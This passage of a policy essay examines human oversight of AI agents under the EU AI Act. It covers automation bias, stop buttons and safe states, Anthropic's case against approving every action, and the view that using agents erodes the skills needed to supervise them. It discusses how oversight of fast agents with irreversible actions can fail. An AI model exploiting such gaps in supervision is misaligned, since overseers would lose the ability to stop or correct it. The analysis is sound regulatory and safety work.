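The duty to enable awareness of automation bias looks particularly weak. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act focuses on providers and so doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty will be hard to enforce. The experiments support their first point. People searching for rare targets had little voluntary control over how many they missed. In Parasuraman's flight simulation, people missed failures because the aid performed steadily and they had other work to do, and telling a supervisor about the bias changes neither condition.

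The article's first paragraph addresses this case. It requires not only a stop button but a system that people can oversee effectively, with measures suited to how autonomous the system is. On that reading, an agent too fast for anyone to stop breaches the duty rather than making it meaningless. A developer could comply by holding irreversible actions for approval, by keeping deleted files, or by having a program halt the agent and then call a person. The requirement of a safe state also helps, since a stop that leaves half a company's files moved and half deleted wouldn't meet it.

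The reply is right about the text, but much depends on how "effectively" is interpreted. The article gives no figure for how many harmful actions a supervisor should catch and no method for finding out. Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details, and *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the bodies writing them draw their members largely from industry.

Lawmakers could set a more definite requirement, such as human approval of every action. Anthropic advises against this, arguing that such rules would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that the test should be whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene effectively. Its evidence includes its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic has a commercial interest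 here, since fewer prompts make the agents it sells more attractive. But the tester study and the reading-speed calculations both support it on this point, and Mitchell and colleagues, who have no such product, also want to save people's attention for decisions that need human judgement.

Anthropic and Mitchell et al. disagree about what a person needs in order to intervene. Anthropic mostly recommends better visibility and simple controls. Mitchell et al. respond to this kind of proposal by arguing that tools alone can't keep a person alert or skilled, and that using agents erodes the abilities needed to supervise them. The redesigned record is a small piece of evidence for their view, because it made people more confident in their mistakes.

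Anthropic's test, whether a person is in a position to intervene, is a sensible standard for the 99.2% of actions that somebody can undo. The other 0.8% usually run too fast for a person to stop, even one who can see the command and reach the stop key, so the chance to intervene has to come before the action runs.
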